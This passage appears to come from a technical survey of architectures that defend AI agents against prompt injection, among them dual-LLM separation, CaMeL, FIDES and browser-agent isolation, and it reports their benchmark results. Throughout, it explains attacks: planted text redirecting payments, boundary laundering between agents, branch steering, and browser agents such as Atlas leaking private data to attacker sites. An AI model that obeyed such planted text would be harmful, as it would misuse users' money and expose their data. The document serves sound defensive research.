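If all modes share one context, an agent with exactly the right permissions can still pay the wrong hotel, because a dishonest hotel's text remains in that context when the model chooses whom to pay. Designers can instead give each mode its own context and pass only selected information between them. The harness can then control the handoff as it controls tool calls. These designs differ mainly in what they let through, from nothing to a plan in ordinary prose.

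### The dual-LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant between two models and ordinary software called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request, chooses the actions and has the tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment. The controller is the part of the harness that sits between the two models, runs the tool calls and stores the results under names such as $VAR1. The privileged model can use these names in its requests but never receives the content they stand for.

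The hotel booking would go like this:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests the hotel emails and web pages. The controller fetches them, stores the text as $OFFERS, and reports only that $OFFERS is ready.
3. The privileged model asks for the best room in $OFFERS on the user's dates for up to $400. The controller puts the real text into this question and sends it to the quarantined model.
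4. The quarantined model answers with a hotel and a price, which the controller stores as $HOTEL and $PRICE.
5. The privileged model requests a calendar entry for the user's dates and a payment of $PRICE to $HOTEL. The controller fills in the values and makes the calls.

The quarantined model is in a read-only mode and the privileged model is in an acting mode, but the two modes run side by side. No model that has read the offers is ever allowed to act. If a hotel's page contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox, the quarantined model might obey it, but it can only write text.

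Willison allowed one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the output has to be one of a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that it matches one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats the protection. The user also still sees the quarantined model's text, so a summary of an email could persuade them to paste private data into a website, much as the agents in Hossen's tests told users to approve access that a service had just refused.

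### What a variable can still contain

In the hotel booking, the privileged model decides to make a payment, but the recipient comes from the quarantined model's output. Planted text can set $HOTEL to the attacker's hotel and $PRICE to $399, although it can't add a step to the task.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described this gap in their 2025 paper on CaMeL, a design that builds on the dual-LLM pattern. Willison (2025) repeats their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain both the document's name and Bob's address, and the quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker can write in the notes, the document may go to the attacker even though the assistant carried out the steps the user wanted in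 the right order.

The problem has two halves, usually called control flow (which steps run and in what order) and data flow (the values that pass through them). The dual-LLM pattern protects only the control flow. Dongol found the same thing in a computer-checked model of the pattern. An injection could not add a tool call, but in one example it made the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply, which the plan then sent.

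### A program with labelled values

In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a complete program before the agent reads anything untrusted. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which language models write well. For the hotel booking, it might look like this:

```
offers = read_hotel_offers()
room = ask_quarantined("Best room for 3-5 April?", offers)
if room.price <= 400:
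    create_event("3-5 April", room.hotel)
    pay(to=room.hotel, amount=room.price)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It labels each value with where the value came from and who may read it. Because `room` depends on `offers`, it inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a security policy. A policy for email might allow a message only if the recipient is trusted, and otherwise require the user's approval.

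A rule like the Multics one for pointers is practical here because the program shows which values went into each call. The interpreter can treat the quarantined model's whole answer as untrusted and still treat the dates as trusted, because they came from the user.

The design also benefits privacy. The company that runs the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's emails, and the quarantined model can be a smaller one that runs on the user's own computer.

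A policy that trusts only recipients named by the user would stop the hotel payment above, because the hotel's name came from strangers. The user would then have to approve the payment, which is probably the right outcome, but the same rule can get in the way elsewhere. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines CaMeL's policy for sending money in AgentDojo, which roughly requires that the recipient come from the user and be allowed to see the details of the payment. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment, because the payee's details are in the bill. But if the user asks to pay Joe back for some flowers and the agent looks up their price on the web, planted text can raise the amount, because the policy doesn't check where the amount came from.

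Someone also has to write and maintain these policies, which the CaMeL paper lists as a weakness. CaMeL doesn't prevent the judgment manipulation that Qu and colleagues describe, such as boasting that gets a poor hotel booked. It also assumes that each tool does only what its description states. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 add-on skills for agents that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

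### What CaMeL costs

The CaMeL paper states that the design "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". Later runs by other researchers support this claim for security, but not for getting useful work done.

*Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL, with its policies switched on, reduced the attack success rate from 28.3% with no defence to 0.4%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed, from 87.0% to 40.4% without an attack and from 72.0% to 37.0% under attack. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, and it completed 29 of the 97 user tasks without an attack. Both papers present competing defences, so the people who ran these tests had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to the test. Still, two separate groups found that almost no attacks succeeded against CaMeL and that it completed fewer than half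 of the tasks.

Much of the loss seems to come from the policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a rerun on AgentDojo's banking tasks in which CaMeL, with its policies on, completed 18 of 48 attempts with each of two models. The paper's own agent completed roughly twice as many, and CaMeL did about as well as that agent with its policies off.

Separating the models itself makes tasks harder to complete, because the privileged model must write code to handle results it will never see. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Even these results required the researchers to add a description of every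 tool's output format. Better models may reduce the loss further, but they can't complete a task if a policy forbids what it requires.

CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested it with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and found that the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens (pieces of text) and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent.

### Letting the planner look

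CaMeL's privileged model writes a program in advance and receives no new information while it runs. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the ordinary agent loop. Its planner, which corresponds to CaMeL's privileged model, chooses one tool call at a time and receives as much of each result as is safe.

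Every piece of data in FIDES has a label with two parts. One part marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. If the agent derives a value *v* from *v₁* to *vₖ*, then *v* is trusted only if all of them are, and

readers(*v*) = readers(*v₁*) ∩ … ∩ readers(*vₖ*).

For example, if the user and a companion may read one file, and the user and a doctor may read another, only the user may read a summary of both files.

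When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context. If a field would make the context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner sees the other fields directly. In a user's inbox, for example, it might see when each email arrived but not what the email contains.

The planner can look inside a variable in two ways. It can open the variable, which puts the text into its context. The context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any consequential call that the planner goes on to request, as under the low-water-mark rule. Or it can send a question about the variable to a quarantined model and require an answer of a particular type, such as yes or no. FIDES adds this type to the label and orders types by how much information they can carry:

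yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A policy can then let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text.

Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and put any meeting in the calendar. The planner fetches the emails into a variable and asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request. The planner reads the answer, which can only be yes or no. If it is yes, the planner asks for the time and participants and passes that second answer to the calendar tool without reading it. Text planted in the emails could create a false meeting, but it couldn't make the planner send an email.

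Costa and colleagues compared FIDES on AgentDojo with a basic agent that has the same policies but no variables. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o without attacks.

| Setting | Basic agent, no policies | Basic agent, policies on | FIDES, policies on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
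| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Variables restored some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies rarely interfered and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 handled them better, raising the travel figure for FIDES from 41% to 68%.

With the policies on, AgentDojo's code recorded three successful attacks on FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was real. With the policies off, 21 real attacks succeeded because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and then continuing. Hiding text in variables therefore isn't enough to prevent attacks if the model may open them freely.

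The version they tested did not restrict answers to fixed types because they judged that most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. The results are therefore evidence for the labels and variables, but not for the yes-or-no channel. The guarantee covers only data that passes directly into a call. If an agent replies to strangers only on days when the user is free, the replies reveal something about the user's calendar even though they contain no calendar data.

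### From nothing to free text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for agents that have to handle untrusted text, including CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern. A designer of modes can usefully sort them by what information from the untrusted text is allowed to reach the model that chooses the actions.

| What it may learn | Example of a design | In the hotel booking | What planted text can still do |
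| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Dual LLM with unopened variables | The agent books $HOTEL without learning its name | Choose what the variable contains |
| A yes or no | Map-reduce | Does this page offer a room on these dates? | Cause a wrong answer |
| A value from a fixed list | Restricted data types | Which of these ten hotels is best? | Get a worse hotel chosen |
| Free text, after fixing the list of calls | Plan-then-execute | Read the pages, then make one payment | Change the details of the payment |
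| Free text, with no fixed list | Ordinary agent loop | Read the pages, then do whatever seems right | Cause anything the mode permits |

In the strictest pattern, the action-selector, the model translates a request into one of a few prepared actions, such as sending a customer the link to their last order, and never receives the result. This works for a simple help desk, but an agent that compares hotels needs to use what it finds.

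In plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. If asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A planted calendar entry can change the body of the email but can't change the recipient or add another call. CaMeL's program is a more flexible version of this list, since it can contain conditions and restrict individual values.

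Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model. For example, a system that collects this month's invoices can use one model per file to check whether it is an invoice, then email the qualifying files in a separate step. A malicious file can affect only its own result. At worst, it is mistaken for an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by writing a fake one.

The context-minimization pattern deals with hostile text from the user. Someone who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add text intended to win a large discount. The system first turns the request into a database search, then deletes the request before the model writes its reply. This amounts to switching modes and clearing the context, so that only the list of current offers carries over.

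### Numbers and lists instead of prose

A choice from a list of *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a choice among ten hotels carries at most about 3.3 bits. That is far too few to encode an instruction, but a long series of choices could encode one, so the designer also has to limit the number of choices.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents on this principle in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The quarantined side can pass only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list to the privileged side. Their shopping agent has to consider product reviews, which anyone can write. A quarantined model scores each review from 0 to 10 on both how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The shopping agent receives only the median of each score and the number of reviews.

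The calendar agent negotiates a meeting by email. It receives the other person's suggested times as choices from a fixed set of slots, while the meeting description stays in an unopened variable. The attack success rate dropped to zero in both cases, and also for a third agent that repairs software.

Jacob and colleagues leave false information out of their threat model, so their figure of zero covers only planted instructions. Taking the median protects the shopping agent against a single dishonest review, but an attacker who writes more than half of the reviews can set the score.

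Limiting the amount of information doesn't always limit the harm either. Seip, Markovinović and Hein argue in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) that a single bit can be enough to send an agent down a harmful path. If the hotel agent's program pays a deposit whenever the hotel requires one, a false "yes" costs the user money.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on an agent that uses a web browser. The agent's plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, since most websites have them. The attacker disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and was taken to the attacker's site. The click was part of the plan, so a rule against adding steps could not catch it. A designer therefore has to work out what each branch would do if a false answer led the agent to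 it, and require a separate check before any payment or deletion.

### A plan written after reading

Many coding agents hand over free text. Claude Code's plan, for example, is a text file with no required structure, according to *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*. In the version Ronacher examined, the agent read this file from disk when it left plan mode and worked from it.

Anthropic's documentation describes a setting that adds a choice to the approval prompt, letting the user approve the plan and clear the planning context together. Clearing the context removes planted text that the agent ignored while planning but might follow later, such as an instruction to wait until it can edit files.

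Clearing the context doesn't help if the planted text has already affected the plan. Suppose a project's README falsely claims that a script must run before any repair. The agent may write this into the plan as a step. After the harness clears the context, the step remains, but the acting model can no longer tell that it came from the README rather than the user's request. The user has also approved it by then. Users can edit the plan before approving it, which protects them if they recognise the step as suspicious.

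The closest test of this problem involves agents that instruct each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL with no added policies. The user asked the lead agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants' details. The lead agent got the details from a database agent and passed the summary to a notification agent. The database contained a planted instruction to also send the details to an outside address.

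The first two agents worked as they should, and the planted text had no effect on their programs. But the lead agent put the summary in the same message as the notification agent's instructions. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and wrote a program that also emailed the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

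They also proved that the example generalizes. In any hierarchy of two or more such agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data, some request will let untrusted data shape an agent's program if users can ask each agent to use any of its tools and pass the result to another.

On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, and 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL. All the remaining successes involved boundary laundering. The attacks were fixed and not designed to exploit the gap, so the 0.2% is a poor guide to what an attacker who knew about it could achieve.

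The remedy splits each handoff into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data in named variables, which it doesn't read. The interpreter rejects any handoff whose instructions depend on a tool's output, and the data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. None of the attacks succeeded against this version. Its task completion rate on AssetOpsBench was 3.2 percentage points lower than that of separate CaMeL agents, but only 0.85 points lower with the two strongest models.

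The hotel agent could use the same split. The instructions would be to add one calendar entry and make one payment of up to $400, and the hotel's name would be passed as data. The split is harder to apply to a coding agent, because the steps of a repair depend on the bug report, which a stranger may have written.

The software repair agent that Jacob and colleagues built offers one way round this:

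1. A quarantined agent reads the bug report. It passes on only the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and the files and line numbers that look relevant.
2. A planner that never sees the report explores a clean copy of the code and writes three plans in ordinary language.
3. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one.
4. Another agent carries out that plan on a clean copy of the code.

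The plan is free text, but the model that wrote it has read nothing from the person who reported the bug. A false report could still send the planner to the wrong file. The design also relies on the project's own files being trustworthy. Bouras and colleagues planted their instructions in places such as README files and source comments, which a planner exploring the project would read.

### When the next step depends on the text

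Costa and colleagues give a precise definition of the tasks that full isolation can handle. Let *D* be the set of possible states of the user's data, and let *S*(*d*) be the set of call sequences, each with its final answer, that complete the task when the data is *d*. The task is data-independent if

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all *d* in *D*,

which means that at least one sequence works whatever the data turns out to be. Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data-independent, because the calls are the same whatever the emails contain. Adding a meeting to the calendar only if somebody has asked for one is data-dependent. The hotel booking would be data-independent if the chosen hotel always had a room, but if the booking fails, the agent has to look at the offers again.

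About 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent by their classification, and 16 of these are in the banking and Slack settings. Xiang and colleagues cite a narrower count of 6 tasks that require the agent to change its plan or policy partway through. They argue that a benchmark with so few of these tasks makes isolation look more useful than it would be in practice.

In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and graph them, but the service has moved and the address in the agent's plan no longer works. A useful agent would look up the new address and adjust its program, but an agent with a fixed plan can only repeat the failed call. A fixed plan is even less suited to debugging, because each failed test determines which file to look at next, and each repair can change the next failure.

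A planner could try to prepare for every possibility. Foerster and colleagues tried this for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the correct place to click depends on what is displayed. Their planner wrote a complete program before seeing the screen, with branches for the situations that might arise. The programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that did not run. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. This is impressive for a planner working without the screen, but few users would accept the loss in performance.

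Seip and colleagues let more information through by checking it first. Suppose the user wants a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. Their system handles the name as follows:

1. A component that hasn't seen the name works out what to expect from trusted sources, which may include the privileged model's own knowledge.
2. Ordinary code compares the name with that expectation.
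3. If they match, the privileged model may read the name and use it.

The attacker can make the check fail but can't make it accept a name they chose. Asking a second model whether the name is right would be less safe, because a package's name can contain an argument for choosing it.

Using Qwen3.8-27B, their agent completed 86.2% of one set of computer tasks under attack, and no attack against it succeeded. Foerster and colleagues' system completed 18.5%. Some of the improvement comes from letting the planner see the trusted parts of the screen, so these figures don't measure how much the checks contributed.

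Such a check needs a trusted source that already has the answer. A booking company's records could confirm that a hotel exists but may not confirm today's price. No independent source can confirm what is in the log of a program that crashed an hour ago.

For these cases, Xiang and colleagues would let untrusted results change the plan, with another model reviewing each change. The reviewer would see a structured record of the proposed change, but never the raw web page or log. In the billing example, it would see that the agent wants to replace one address with another and adjust the code that reads the reply. They accept that relying on a model's judgment rules out a full guarantee, so they aim to make easy attacks fail and successful ones require a lot of effort. Their position paper includes no experiments, so it is unclear how often such a reviewer would be fooled. The new address could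 itself come from an attacker, and a short record of the change might leave out the context that would make it look suspicious.

An agent that fixes bugs reported by strangers has to let those reports influence what it does. Its designer can restrict what passes from the read-only context to the acting one, but much of the protection has to come from limiting which files the agent may change and reviewing the result before anyone uses it.

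## Reading and acting in web browsers

Web browsers don't fit the assumption in CaMeL and FIDES that each tool does one thing and returns results that the harness can label. One page of a hotel site can show the user's saved card, the site's own buttons and a stranger's review, all from the same server. The agent's main tool is a click, which might open a photo, post a comment or cancel a booking. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the harness can't predict the effect, because the page's scripts and the site's server determine it. A read-only mode can't simply forbid clicking, because an agent can hardly browse without it.

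### The same-origin policy

Browsers already keep websites apart. The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, stops a script on one site from reading data that belongs to another. A page's origin *o*(*w*) is the combination of its scheme (http or https), host name and port number. When a script on page *w₁* requests data from page *w₂*, the browser allows it only if

*o*(*w₁*) = *o*(*w₂*).

A user can therefore have a bank's site open in one tab and a malicious page in another. The policy also covers frames, which are pages, such as advertisements, embedded in other pages.

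The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people, who may copy an address from an email into a booking form. An agent in the browser can also copy information between sites, and it may have read several sites in one context. If planted text on a malicious page gets the agent to type the user's bank details into a form there, the browser's check doesn't apply because no script has crossed between the sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

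### Seven browsers in early 2026

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, of the University of Washington, tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents in late January and early February 2026. They put test pages on two domains, embedded some in others, and manually asked each agent what it could read and do. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its Agent Mode.

| Agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
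| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
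| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows can both read another site's content and act on a page, which is what an attacker needs to steal data. Copilot reads other tabs freely but seems unable to type into a page. Firefox is the most restricted. The only page content its agent receives is the text of the outer page, without any frames, which Firefox puts into a visible prompt when the user presses a button.

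Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, both from an embedded frame to the surrounding page and from the page to the frame. A malicious advertisement that steals from the surrounding page is probably the more realistic case, because sites with private content often refuse to load inside other sites. For the other three agents, Claude, Comet and Gemini, they showed only that the conditions for an attack exist. Their basic test was mild because the user asked the agent to follow the page's instructions. Atlas complied, while the other three refused, apparently because of their models' training. A more sophisticated attack might still succeed against them.

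Claude for Chrome could also read passwords hidden behind dots and run its own scripts inside any page or frame. It is a browser extension with access to every site, whereas browser makers built the other agents into their browsers.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies to the report. OpenAI declined it because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared, though Perplexity later declined it too, according to a University of Washington account. Trail of Bits did not name the products it attacked in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

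*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later supplied the evidence that OpenAI found missing. In its benchmark, agents handled private data on one imitation site and then did an ordinary task on another, where planted text contained a request for the data. Atlas wrote the exact data into the second site in 99 of 150 runs, even though the text was written by hand and not tuned against Atlas.

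Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked for a summary of the whole page in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the frame's private data every time. It did not leak data this way when it visited the two sites one after the other without planted text.

### Chrome's two sets of sites

Google published a design for limiting Chrome's agent in December 2025, shortly before the Washington tests. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two sets of origins for each session. The agent may read pages from the read-only set *R*, and may read, click and type on pages from the read-writable set *W*. Data from sites in either set can therefore move only to sites in *W*. In the hotel booking, review sites would belong in *R* and the booking site in *W*.

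When the planning model proposes a site, a component called the gating function decides whether the task needs it. If the site isn't in the readable set, a variant of Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a separate model, checks its relevance before Chrome adds it. The same check applies when a page redirects the agent automatically. A user can share an open page with the agent, but the planner still needs approval to add other sites.

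Neither the gating function nor the critic receives the text of web pages. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action, so text on a page can't influence it directly. This design is much like that of Claude Code's classifier and has a similar gap. The planner does read the pages, and planted text could lead it to propose a plausible site that the attacker controls. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome judges relevance or how well that judgment resists malicious input.

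Some of Chrome's other checks follow fixed rules:

- The agent may open a web address that the model wrote only if the address is already public, as in OpenAI's defence against leaks through links.
- Chrome asks the user before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks.
- It also asks before signing in with a stored password, which the model never receives.

The first version of the design tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks. Chrome could therefore restrict where the agent acted before it could restrict what the agent read. This fits the Washington results, in which Gemini still read frames from other sites several weeks later. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described Chrome's defences again, and it mentioned a limit to relevant sites but no separate read-only set.

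Even with both sets in place, the design sorts whole sites, not parts of a page. The booking site has to be in *W*, so the reviews that strangers have written on it are in *W* too. Attacks can also reach the agent through routes other than web pages. Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that malicious extensions could manipulate agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

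### Logged-out browsing and permission by tab

An agent that browses without the user's logins gives an attacker little to steal and can't act in the user's name. In the Washington tests, Atlas in Agent Mode read the user's personal version of a page, or text the user had typed into a page, only after the user had switched it to a logged-in state. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. However, the logged-in state persists, so a user who turns it on for one task leaves it on for the next unless they turn it off.

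Claude for Chrome uses the logins in the user's own browser. The user chooses which tabs to include in a request, and Anthropic blocks the agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks. A broader setting with a "HIGH RISK" warning lets the agent take most actions on the web. Choosing tabs limits which sites the agent can combine, but whether it follows instructions on a page in those tabs still depends on the model. The user also has to know in advance which combinations of sites are dangerous.

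An agent browsing logged out can compare public prices for the hotel task, but it can't read the inbox or add a calendar entry, because both need an account.

### When one site holds both

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that extends the same-origin policy to the agent. It labels data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes the data to a different site. On their own benchmark, it reduced the leak rate to zero and slowed BrowserOS by 2% to 6%.

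Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy isn't sufficient, because an agent can leak account details in a public comment on the same site. They also argue that it isn't necessary, because users often want data to cross between sites, for example when an agent collects laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app.

Their own system, SPIDES, applies the labels and variables of FIDES to individual elements of a page. The user lists the sites whose owners they trust and has accounts only on those. The owners mark which elements contain strangers' text and which sites may receive private data. The harness then treats a click differently depending on where it lands:

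- On a trusted site, the click might act through the user's account. The harness allows it only if nothing untrusted has entered the agent's context or the call's arguments.
- On any other site, the click can send data but has no account to act through. The harness allows it if nothing untrusted influenced it, or if all the data involved may go to that site.

If a call fails these tests, SPIDES asks the user. The rule is stricter on trusted sites because a mistake there can do more damage. It also means the harness doesn't need to work out whether a particular click reads or acts.

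Zverev and colleagues compared defences on 28 linked websites that they built, with 56 tasks, 56 attacks and five models. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates a model's output as soon as it reads untrusted text. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and none succeeded against SPIDES. These rates don't estimate how often real attacks would work, because real models resist some planted text. When there was no attack, SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the tasks. It needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, from a simulated user who always judged requests correctly.

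The labels in this test were correct because the researchers wrote them. On real sites, the owners would have to add the labels, and SPIDES treats any unlabelled element on a trusted site as trusted and public. If an owner forgot to label a new review box, text planted there by an attacker would go straight to the agent.

### Masking the screen

Seip and colleagues start from the opposite default. Their system masks the whole screen and reveals only the parts it has reason to trust, without relying on labels from site owners. It counts content as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change it. This includes trivial items such as the time of a post, because a rule about who can change the text is easier to apply consistently than a guess about whether the text could carry an attack.

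The system makes its rules from the accessibility tree, the structured description of a screen that software for blind users relies on:

1. The harness replaces each piece of text in the page's content with its length. The type and identifiers of each element remain.
2. A model studies this skeleton and proposes which parts only the operator can write.
3. It deletes rules that are too broad or match nothing.
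4. The system compares rules about whole sections with the real text and drops any that cover a stranger's words.

The comparison in the last step can remove a rule but never add one, so planted text can't cause anything new to be trusted, although it might keep a faulty rule from being removed. The harness stores the rules for each type of page, such as every post in a forum, and applies them with ordinary code before the privileged model receives a screenshot. It also blocks clicks and typing in the masked areas.

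A missed mask shows the privileged model an attacker's text and breaks the guarantee, while an unnecessary mask only hides something harmless, such as a button the agent needs. Seip and colleagues therefore accepted many unnecessary masks to avoid missing any. They checked the rules on 160 hand-labelled screens from websites and desktop programs. The system masked all 6,467 untrusted items of free text on these screens. It also masked 61.8% or 76.8% of the trusted items, depending on which model wrote the rules.

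A competing system, UCM, shows everything by default and masks what it identifies as untrusted. When the same two models chose what to mask on the web pages, UCM left 36.7% and 44.1% of the untrusted free text visible but hid only about 5% of the trusted items. At most 6.8% of attacks succeeded against UCM in the SPIDES test, where it had correct labels, so most of its weakness seems to come from the labelling.

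No attack succeeded against Seip and colleagues' agent in any of their three sets of attacks. In one set, 46.2% of the attacks succeeded at least once in three runs against an unprotected agent with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. But so much masking also reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. On 99 harmless web tasks, the masked agent completed 50.5% and the unprotected one 90.9%. The masked agent also used about four times as many tokens, even with caching.

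Some of the lost tasks require information that only a stranger can supply, such as a seller's description of a laptop. The system also doesn't protect secrets, so the agent could still post private information in a public forum.

### Prismata

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) limits what text planted in a site can do by restricting which parts of a page the agent may read and which it may use. In one example, a shopping agent is supposed to order a bow tie, but a product review contains an instruction to reset the user's password. The agent needs the site's buttons and perhaps its reviews, but nothing in the account settings.

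The system needs no labels from site owners. It derives permissions from the structure of the page, in which each element sits inside a chain of larger ones:

1. A model that receives only the user's request decides which kinds of content the task needs, such as reviews or advertisements. The harness removes the rest.
2. For every button, link and form field, another model decides whether the task needs it. This model receives the request and the chain of elements that leads to the control, but no other part of the page.
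3. A further pass labels content from the outside in. If a heading such as "Reviews" signals that strangers' text follows, everything inside that section becomes read-only or disappears before the labelling model reads it.
4. Ordinary code gives each element *e* the lower of the two resulting permissions and rejects any action that exceeds it.

The last step can be written as

permission(*e*) = min(gate(*e*), label(*e*)),

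where gate(*e*) comes from step 2 and label(*e*) from step 3. In the example, the review isn't part of the chain that leads to the password button. The model that disables the button never reads the review, so the review can't change its decision.

An attacker could influence both decisions only if the planted text was on the chain leading to a control and nothing before it showed that the content came from a stranger. Villa and colleagues looked for such cases in 5,664 real web pages, using language models to find the untrusted text. Of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 1,086 contained something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those (about 0.1% of all the untrusted content) had no warning sign before them.

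Villa and colleagues reduce this figure to 0.017% by leaving out 79 ordinary links, arguing that following a link should not change anything on a well-built site. Google Web Accelerator caused problems on sites that broke this convention, so 0.1% is the safer figure.

In tests with three kinds of deceptive pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. A click on the planted content was enough for an attack to count as successful. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. When the agent was under attack, Prismata raised the completion rate from 4.5% to 23.0%, because the agent was no longer distracted. On 20 tasks with adaptive versions of the pop-ups, Prismata reduced the attack success rate from between 65% and 100% to zero.

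Pop-ups are fairly easy to defend against because few tasks need them and the harness can remove them. In a test closer to the password example, attacks tried to change the email address on a user's account. Only one of 21 attempts worked without the defence, so the test provides little evidence about how well Prismata works. Prismata also handles only text, and a fake review can still lead the agent to choose a worse product.

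### Enforcement or judgment

All these designs use some ordinary code, but they differ in what they leave to a model.

| Design | What is enforced | What a model still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox AI Mode | The agent gets one page's text and can't act | What to write in the summary |
| Atlas, logged out | The agent has no access to the user's accounts | Whether to obey a page |
| Claude for Chrome | Some sensitive sites stay blocked | Whether to obey a page in a permitted tab |
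| Chrome with Gemini | The agent can't act outside the approved sites | Which sites to approve, and whether an action fits the request |
| SPIDES | Untrusted text can't trigger an action on a trusted site without approval | Nothing that affects this rule, if the labels are right |
| Seip and colleagues' system | The agent can't click or type in masked areas | Which areas to reveal, mostly from structure without text |
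| Prismata | The agent can't use a disabled control | Which controls the task needs |

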